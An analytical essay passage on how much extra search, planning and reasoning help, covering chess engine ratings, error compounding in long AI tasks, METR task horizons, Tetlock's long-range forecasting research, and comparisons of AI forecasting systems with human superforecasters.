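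The direct way to measure what extra search is worth is to play games. Stockfish's developers ran a 1,000-game match between two copies of the program, one of which had eight times as long to think. It won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5. At about a million positions a second, even the slower copy was examining more than a million positions for a typical move, so the whole match took place in the region where Guinn found little change. By his measure, those three doublings would have changed at most about 15 moves in every hundred. (Guinn himself expects a player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time to win 60 to 70 percent of games.)

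### Felten's argument from chess ratings

Chess ratings are a better measure because they come from results. In the system that Arpad Elo proposed, the gap between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points the stronger player will take, counting a draw as half a point. If the gap is D, the formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player rated 100 points higher should score 64 percent, and one rated 200 points higher should score 76 percent.

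In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in a piece for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms had grown exponentially. Thompson and colleagues later found that exponential inputs had also produced linear gains in weather forecasting.

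Felten applied this to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose designing better machines is like chess, so that a machine's performance as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence would then grow over time T roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this assumption very plausible, though he didn't claim to know it was true, and he thought that believers in an explosion had to show otherwise.

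Some of Felten's readers replied that a linear rise in Elo ratings is really an exponential rise in quality. Felten accepts the mathematics in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Exponentiating an Elo rating gives a new rating, which he calls ExpElo, that yields exactly the same predictions about who will win. On that scale, chess programs improved exponentially.

The table shows how much this choice matters. It compares a program given extra computing with a copy given none, assuming that each doubling of computing adds 50 Elo points.

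| Computing multiplied by | Elo points gained | Ratio of points won to points lost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 1.3 | 57% |
| 8 | 150 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 1,024 | 500 | 18 | 95% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,000 | 316 | 99.7% |

Each column after the first gives a different measure of the same results. The Elo rating grows logarithmically with computing. The ratio of points won to points lost, which measures the odds of winning, grows as C^0.415, which is slower than proportionally but much faster than logarithmically. The expected score levels off because a player can't do better than win every game.

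Felten thinks Elo is the natural scale for chess. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about superintelligence, and the US Chess Federation's classes of player are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart. This suggests the scale is convenient for ranking people, but not that the step from 1,800 to 2,000 is as large as the step from 3,200 to 3,400 in any deeper sense. A reader, Sami Liedes, commented that chess results only put players in order, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but he thought other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as an image-recognition system's error rate.

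Guinn can still find support in the Elo figures. The program with eight times as long to think as its opponent gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling, when the opponent had about a minute for the whole game. Two other matches imply that the same advantage added roughly 390 points, or 130 per doubling, when the opponent had ten seconds. Extra thinking time therefore seems to help a program less when it already has plenty, even on Felten's preferred scale.

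Chess also has a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. Felten imagined a player who errs on one move in a hundred, or about once every two games if each game has fifty moves. She would draw her error-free games even against a perfect opponent, which would give her at least a quarter of the points and put her within about 200 Elo points of perfection. Felten cited research by Ken Regan to put a perfect player's rating at around 3,600, and he expected progress to flatten within a few years.

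Stockfish 15.1 has since reached more than 4,000 on some rating lists, but this doesn't refute the estimate because ratings from different lists aren't comparable. The flattening he predicted is visible in how often the best programs draw. From balanced openings, they now draw with rivals of similar strength nearly 100 percent of the time, so testers use starting positions that favour one side to find out which program is stronger. More search wins few extra games at this level because there is little left to improve. This doesn't show that more search would help as little in business or war, where nobody is close to perfect play.

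### Judging a position without searching it

A planner can avoid much of the branching by learning to judge a situation without following it to the end. Chess programs search some way ahead and then estimate how good each resulting position is. A shallow search with an accurate estimate can be as useful as a much deeper one with a poor estimate.

Stockfish used to make this estimate with rules written by chess experts. In August 2020, a few months after Guinn's paper, its developers added a small neural network trained on the results of searching millions of positions. The network in effect stores what those searches found and applies it to new positions. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, the old rules were about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, and the developers removed them in 2023. At 73 points per doubling of thinking time, a gain of 250 points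 equals the gain from roughly eleven times as much thinking time.

Further improvements have had a similar effect. At the slower of two speeds the developers tested, Stockfish 14 would need about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it. Stockfish 14 already had a neural network, so this gain is in addition to the gain from adding one.

The neural-network program AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish when Guinn wrote, but he thought neural networks would level off too. Even if he is right about any single network, developers can replace it. Each better method of judging positions makes a program stronger for the same amount of search, and more search then improves it from that higher level.

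### Breaking a plan into parts

People rarely plan one move at a time. Someone travelling from Leeds to Tokyo first decides to fly, then chooses a flight, then works out how to get to the airport. She is using abstraction, which means leaving out details that won't affect the decision, such as which foot to put out of the door first. She is also using subgoals, which are intermediate points that she can plan towards separately.

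Subgoals can greatly reduce the search a plan requires. Searching a 20-step plan with ten options at each step means examining 10^20 possibilities. If the planner can identify three good intermediate points, she has four separate five-step problems and needs to examine only 4 × 10^5, or 400,000, possibilities. A 40-step plan would have eight such problems, so the work grows in proportion to the plan's length rather than exponentially.

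Dividing a plan into parts helps only if the planner can find good subgoals and the parts don't interfere with one another. Chess is hard to divide because an opponent is trying to disrupt the plan, and a small difference in where one pawn stands can decide the game twenty moves later. Building a house is easier to divide because the electrician needs to know where the walls are but not how the bricklayer built them. Guinn's claim that branching is inherently exponential in most planning is therefore too strong, since it applies only to plans that nobody knows how to divide.

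### When the planner's model is wrong

A chess player knows exactly what each move will do, but most planners have only an approximate model of their world, so looking further ahead makes their predictions less reliable as well as taking more computation. Suppose a manager's model of her market predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time. After 14 steps, the chance that every prediction was right is slightly less than half. If she searches 50 steps ahead, she spends most of her effort comparing futures that won't happen.

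A planner who looks further ahead may choose a worse plan. A search picks whichever plan looks best, and some plans look best only because her model is wrong about them. The more plans she compares, the more likely she is to find one of these. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner whose model is estimated from limited data can get better results by planning over a shorter horizon than the one she cares about. As the data improve, the best planning horizon gets longer.

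As in weather forecasting, a more capable planner could reduce this model error by learning a better model. She could also take a few steps, look at the result and plan again.

### Carrying out a long plan

Someone also has to carry out the plan, and here small improvements can have much larger effects. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, any single mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. The length of task at which it succeeds half the time is

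n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

If errors are independent, a planner that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the achievable task about ten times longer, whereas examining ten times as many chess positions adds only a fixed number of half-moves to the search depth.

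*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes progress in AI look slower than it is. A test of single steps would show the improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent as less than one percentage point.

One study tested how well large language models carry out someone else's plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't have to choose a strategy or recall any facts.

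Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in the main test fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

The models also made more mistakes as the task went on, which breaks the formula's assumption of constant reliability. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse a model did at turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It may happen because developers train language models to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one. Larger models still showed the effect, but the "thinking" models they tested, which developers train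 to reason at length before answering, did not.

In a final test, the models had to add up many words in a single turn, with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. Newer models have since replaced these three, which date from 2025.

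The task is much simpler than real work. Sinha and colleagues say that improving at it is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans. Their scoring also treats every mistake as final. An agent that can notice and undo mistakes could complete much longer tasks than the formula predicts.

### Task horizons and half-lives

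METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has the best-known measurements on more realistic work. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50 percent task horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time.

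The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that these curves look much like the formula for a chain of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its task horizon would then work like the half-life of a radioactive material. If it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

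This model implies that tasks must be much shorter to be completed with high reliability. The task length for 80 percent success should be about a third of the length for 50 percent, and the length for 99 percent should be about a seventieth. METR measured 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Humans did better on long tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate, perhaps because they are better at recovering from mistakes.

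Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant. An analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that it declines as a task goes on, so agents do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than the half-life model predicts.

But the curves can't establish this either, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, because some tasks are harder than others that take a human just as long. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would complete about 47 percent of one-hour tasks and 44 percent of two-hour tasks. With a single half-life, doubling the length would cut its success rate from 47 to about 22 percent. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task.

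Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. METR found that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that the tasks differ widely in difficulty. Zhao used repeated runs to test the failure rate. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a constant or falling rate, but only under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

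### How fast the tasks are getting longer

For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the 50 percent task horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing now grows about tenfold a year. If it grew that fast between 2019 and early 2025, the task horizon grew roughly as the square root of computing, so a thousand times more computing would allow tasks about thirty times as long. This comparison is very rough, and developers changed much else in those years, but returns on this measure have been far better than logarithmic.

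The latest figures are much less certain. METR estimated a task horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The best systems now succeed at most of the tasks, so their estimated horizons depend increasingly on METR's method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Since May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Earlier figures also rested on little data. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 had their task horizons.

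The figures also apply only to certain kinds of work. METR (2026) found task horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks. The people METR times are new to the project. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messier work.

A task horizon also differs from a forecast horizon. It measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need, not how far into the future the system can predict. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. They can run the program, see what went wrong and fix it, so they don't have to foresee each problem. An agent could complete a 12-hour programming task without being able to usefully predict tomorrow's share prices. A programmer might need only an hour to write software that predicts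 eclipses a century ahead.

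## How far ahead can human affairs be forecast at all?

Meteorologists can estimate the limit of their own forecasts with a model of the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable model of society for forecasting wars, elections or school grades. Researchers have to work from the record of past forecasts, and a bad record could mean that the forecasters were poor or that nobody could have done better. Guinn's conclusion depends on the second explanation, because if people are just poor forecasters, a more capable reasoner could do much better.

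### Error that better forecasting could remove

Researchers usually ask forecasters for probabilities and grade these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster gives it a probability f. Her average score on such events is

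p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term is reducible error, which she could remove with better judgement. The first is irreducible and remains even if she states the chance exactly right. If a coup has a 30 percent chance and she says 60 percent, she scores 0.30 on average. With perfect judgement, she would say 30 percent and average 0.21.

The "true chance" depends on what the forecaster is able to know. A newspaper reader's best estimate of the chance of a coup next month may be 30 percent, while the general planning it would say 95 percent. New data can therefore remove error that no amount of thinking about the old data could. In a deterministic world, Laplace's imagined calculator, which knows the complete state of the world and its laws, would have no irreducible error.

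No one can work out the probability of nuclear war from the historical record, because history runs only once. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that we will never know whether the yearly risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, there was a 28 percent chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years. In 1997, specialists in nuclear proliferation had put the 25-year risk at 11 percent on average, and other forecasters had put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but the same reasoning would have earned them the worse score if one had.

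### What Tetlock's experts got wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 experts mostly forecast events one to five years ahead, such as whether a country's ruling party would keep its majority. They did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did. They also had trouble beating base rates when forecasting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

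People often cite the book as proof that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, or that forecasting is hopeless beyond five years. Tetlock and colleagues reject both readings. The experts did beat chance, and the book had no data that bore directly on longer forecasts. Accuracy did decline with lead time. But when Luke Muehlhauser checked the figures for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), he found that it had fallen less by the fifth year than he had assumed from hearing the claim repeated. (Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation.)

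The experts' failure to beat a base rate doesn't show that nobody could beat it. They may have lacked training in probability or a reason to care about their scores.

### Better forecasters saw three times as far

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, tested whether some people could do better. From 2011 to 2015, it entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. The volunteers answered questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a certain date. The project called its best performers superforecasters, and most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects.

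Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* collects the main results. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37 on a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, or about 0.13 and 0.19 on the usual scale. The project picked the superforecasters for their scores, so luck may explain part of that gap, but they did even better the following year.

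The superforecasters' forecasts 300 days out were more accurate than the other participants' forecasts 100 days out. Exponentially greater effort can't explain this. Sotala notes that at least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. They did make finer distinctions than the others, such as between a 3 and a 4 percent chance. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 5 percent made the forecasts less accurate, so these distinctions contained real information.

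This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters are well short of any limit on accuracy when predicting several months ahead, but it doesn't show how far short superforecasters are. The first tripling may have come from fixing easy mistakes, and a second might be much harder or impossible.

In this line of research, short training exercises improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 percent, and selecting the best forecasters improved it by 25 to 40 percent. A newspaper columnist reported that the superforecasters also beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data by about 30 percent. If so, good judgement mattered more than access to secret data. But the columnist's source was an unnamed participant in the project, and nobody has officially published the analysts' scores.

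### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. In 2015 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence of anyone predicting politics or economics ten years out, "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In 2022 he could test that claim by scoring some much longer-range forecasts he had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

For each country on a list, the forecasters estimated the chance that it would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they did the same for changes to national borders. They spent about a minute on each country. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a baseline that always forecasts the rate at which changes actually happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

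| Years ahead | Nuclear: baseline | Nuclear: non-specialists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: baseline | Borders: non-specialists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts had about half the baseline's error. On borders, everyone's forecasts were only slightly better than the baseline 25 years out, and the specialists had no advantage at any range.

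Scores get worse with time partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, so there is more to get wrong. A fairer measure of foresight is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a change that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that nuclear specialists scored 98 percent at five years and 97 percent at 25, while non-specialists fell from 93 to 89 percent. On borders, both groups fell from 86 to 75 percent.

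So forecasts made in 1997 after a few minutes' thought contained real information about 2022. This is limited evidence, because only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues had also deliberately chosen slow-moving questions that gave forecasters a chance, which they call "loading the methodological dice".

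Iran shows how much a forecasting score can depend on luck. The specialists gave it a 52 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and it didn't. Nobody can say whether their estimate was a mistake or a sensible forecast of a near miss. If Iran had tested a bomb, the specialists' lead over the others would have grown slightly, but it would have shrunk if the test had set off an arms race across the Middle East.

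Some of the error was removable. Averaging several people's forecasts beat the typical individual, and it helped most at 25 years. Averaging uses only facts that someone in the group already had, so at least part of the individuals' error was random noise in their judgements. Many forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of a change in the next five years should put it at 67 percent over 25 years if the risk stays constant, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Most people who started at 10 percent or more ended up below what this rule implies. A computer can easily apply rules for combining probabilities correctly.

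### Why nuclear weapons were easier than borders

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist and one of the three commentators, suggested that "causal regularity" makes a subject predictable. A government that wants a nuclear bomb needs particular technology and a strong enough motive, and foreign pressure may stop it. Those conditions are much the same everywhere. Borders change for many different local reasons, so knowing about secession in Sudan is little help in forecasting it in Quebec.

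He also argued that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for experts to forecast from, but not so regular that anyone can see what is coming, as anyone can see that Norway won't build a nuclear bomb. In his own research, the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes democratic is easier to forecast over the long range than the short. It is hard to predict when an individual revolution will happen, but a slow tendency has time to become visible over decades.

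Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the decline in accuracy and extended it. On that curve, forecasts of borders become no better than always saying "50 percent" after a little more than 50 years, while nuclear forecasts are still better than that after 100. Beating "50 percent" takes very little skill when events are rare, because always saying "no change" also does it easily. The curve is based on only three lead times, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for 2097.

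### Why the long-range record is so thin

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from older long-range forecasts, and mostly couldn't. He gives seven reasons in his review for Open Philanthropy:

- Many forecasts are too vague to mark. One from 1964 says that "reliable weather forecasts" will be in use between 1972 and 1988.
- Even for a precise forecast, the figures needed to check it may not exist decades later.
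- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were.
- There is usually no baseline to compare with, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts were hard.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since often nobody planned to check.
- The studies weren't designed to show what made some forecasts better than others.
- Past forecasters may have worked too differently from today's for their record to carry over.

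Because of these problems, famous successes and failures are weak evidence about whether long-range forecasting is possible. People on both sides pick out a few examples that support their view.

Arguing doesn't seem to be a substitute for a track record. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity's survival for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. At least one group must have been making a large removable error, but nobody could show which group it was.

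### Thousands of facts about each family

Tetlock's forecasters relied on memory and judgement. A computer with detailed records might do much better, and Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this on ordinary lives in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Their project, the Fragile Families Challenge, used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. Researchers received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes for the child or household at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the parent had been laid off. The organisers had the outcomes for every family but withheld some to score the predictions.

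160 teams built models, many using machine learning. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark based on four variables that a sociologist might have picked in advance. On a scale where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be if the forecaster had predicted the average for everyone.

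Salganik and colleagues also found that prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, with the teams mostly making large errors on the same children. A more advanced algorithm is therefore unlikely to have done much better with the same data, although the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from, and some methods need far more.

In a follow-up published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the models' predictions had been wrong. Some of the error came from events after the last survey, and is irreducible for a forecaster working from data collected at age nine. Some came from things the survey had omitted or measured badly, and could have been reduced by asking better questions. Lundberg and colleagues think we should expect unpredictability in many predictions of this sort, even with large datasets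 and complex algorithms.

Newer work suggests that richer data can still help. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network on Danish government records, which log jobs, income, addresses and medical visits day by day for millions of people. It predicted early deaths better than earlier methods did. The result isn't directly comparable with the older work, because many people who die early are already ill and have medical records showing it, whereas there may be nothing on file to suggest an eviction six years away.

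### Running history more than once

Researchers studying hit songs found a way around the problem that history runs only once. In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

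All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, yet they produced different hits. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another. Early visitors' choices influenced later visitors, so small accidental leads grew. The best songs, as judged by the people who chose independently, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

A forecaster who knew only the songs and the audience's general taste could not have predicted that variation, but one who also knew who would arrive first in each world, and what each of them liked, could in principle have done better.

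Online sharing seems to work in much the same way. In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely links would spread on Twitter, using extensive data about the users, the content and how earlier posts had done. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated sharing on an artificial network. Prediction there could be very good when the forecaster had perfect knowledge, but even a small uncertainty about a post's quality lowered the limit a lot. They concluded that the realistic limit was probably not far above what they had achieved, though that depends on real sharing working as it does in the simulation.

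The limit also applies to forecasts made before anyone has shared the post. In 2014 Justin Cheng and colleagues waited until a Facebook photo had a few reshares, then predicted whether that number would double. They were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Forecasts that undo themselves

Share prices are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that traders remove patterns by trading on them. If traders learn that a share now selling for $100 will be worth $110 next Friday, they buy it today, which pushes the price up to nearly $110 and removes most of the predictable rise. As traders get better at finding patterns, fewer remain.

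David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this in 2016 with 97 patterns that academics had claimed could predict share returns. Between the end of each original study's data and its publication, profits from the patterns were 26 percent lower than in the study, which suggests that some of the patterns were flukes. After publication, profits were 58 percent lower than in the study. Much of the extra drop probably came from investors trading on the research.

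Guinn lists stock-market models among his chaotic systems, but prices would be hard to predict even without chaos, because they already reflect whatever thousands of forecasters could easily foresee. So we can't learn much about how predictable companies are from the fact that most investors fail to beat the market. A trader who could see further than everyone else would profit until the others caught up.

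In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved more generally that when players are unsure of each other's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players can never learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever method they use to learn. A simple game illustrates the difficulty. Ann and Bob each show heads or tails, and Ann wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they don't. If Ann notices that Bob favours heads, she starts playing heads. Bob sees this and moves to tails, so Ann's prediction fails because she acted on it.

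More intelligence on both sides doesn't help. But the theorem applies only to certain games, and to players who learn about each other only by watching what the other does. It also assumes that both players are perfectly rational. People aren't, and even fairly simple programs can beat people at guessing games by spotting habits they don't know they have.

### What stays predictable for decades

Some human affairs change slowly enough that people can forecast them a generation ahead. In one example listed by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in 1980 expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so the forecast was only 3 percent too high. The forecast took little insight, because it amounts to growth of 1.8 percent a year, close to the rate at the time.

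Insight mattered more for the next 25 years. The same growth rate would have produced 9.5 billion people by 2025, but the actual number was about 8.2 billion. In 2000 the United Nations had forecast about 7.9 billion, because its demographers allowed for falling birth rates. They also knew that everyone who would be over 25 in 2025 was already alive. They were less certain how many children people would choose to have, which demographers have got badly wrong before. In the 1930s and 1940s, American experts expected their country's population to stop growing and did not foresee the baby boom.

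Contracts and laws make other parts of the future predictable. After the Second World War, Britain agreed to repay an American loan in fifty yearly instalments. It put off six of them and made the last payment at the end of 2006, so a reader of the agreement in 1946 could have predicted the date to within six years. The United States has held a presidential election every four years since 1792, even during its civil war. It will very probably hold one in November 2048, though nobody can predict the winner.

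Guinn's suggestion that nobody may be able to predict events on the human scale more than a few minutes, hours or days ahead is therefore much too sweeping. But these examples only partly weaken his main argument. Anyone can read a loan agreement or an election law, and a superintelligence would read them no better. It would have more to gain on questions like nuclear proliferation, where the causes are regular but most people don't see them, and nobody knows how many questions are like that.

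## Do more capable AI systems forecast further ahead than people?

In the last few years, AI systems have begun to answer the same forecasting questions about politics, business and science as the best human forecasters. These comparisons are the most direct test so far of whether a more capable reasoner can forecast further ahead. By late 2026, the best AI systems were roughly as accurate as the best people on events a few months away. There is far less evidence about forecasts of several years, because the systems are too new.

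### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters start from a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, which its developers trained for general use. Someone else, often a startup or a hobbyist, then adds a "scaffold", a program that takes the model through a long research process. A typical system works like this:

1. It breaks the question into parts, searches the web and the news for each part, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.
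2. It reasons about what it has found, usually starting from how often similar events have happened before.
3. It makes several forecasts, often with models from different companies, and combines them, for example by taking the median.
4. It may then correct a known bias. If events that it calls 90 percent likely happen only 80 percent of the time, its developer can make it report 80 percent instead. This is called calibration.

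Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system, from the company FutureSearch. The question was whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had split the work among three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7 percent, partly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of vaccine research had failed.

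Some developers also train the model itself on questions whose answers they already know. They give it only information from before the event and reward its forecast according to its score, which makes reasoning that scored well more likely in future. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) is about doing this on a very large scale. Training needs many questions because a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. A sensible forecast of 30 percent scores badly whenever the event happens.

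Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that developers can wipe an AI's memory and give it the same past question again with different instructions. This is an advantage over people, who can't forget a result such as who won an election.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is again the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives one event an 80 percent chance and it happens, and gives another a 30 percent chance and it doesn't. The errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is the average of the squares, 0.065. Forecasts of 100 percent and 0 percent would have scored a perfect 0, but if the second event had happened, they would have scored 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 for saying 50 percent both times.

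Since March 2026 ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasting, has reported a "Brier Index" instead, so that higher scores are better. The index is calculated by subtracting the square root of the Brier score from 1 and multiplying the result by 100. The first forecaster's 0.065 becomes 74.5, constant guesses of 50 percent score 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

### AI against the superforecasters

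The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, often about one-off events. The rest are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) says some questions, such as those about chess players' ratings, have little practical relevance.

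When the benchmark began, *ForecastBench* (2024) reported that the leading language models were worse than both superforecasters and the median forecast from the general public. A year later, the public had fallen from second place to twenty-second. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

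The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had probably caught up. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. If these systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce gaps like those observed between 14 and 41 percent of the time, which is too often to conclude that their accuracy differs. Seventeen newer entries also ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions alone, where looking up many figures quickly helps.

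Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The human sample is also small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The AI systems answered up to 3,076 questions, none of them the same as the superforecasters'. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

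### AI against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest. A team of ten paid "Pro" forecasters answers the same questions as the AI bots during the same months, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The organisers pick the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combine their forecasts into one team forecast.

The score compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities each team gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros, for example 57 percent where the Pros gave 70.

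| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The spring 2026 figure comes from 99 questions that the two teams shared, out of 297 for the bots. The questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May, so the longest looked less than five months ahead. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the shared questions, but Metaculus found that the bots often won by more when they did win. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the latest result in December. (The last interval in the table is an estimate based on the p-value he gives.)

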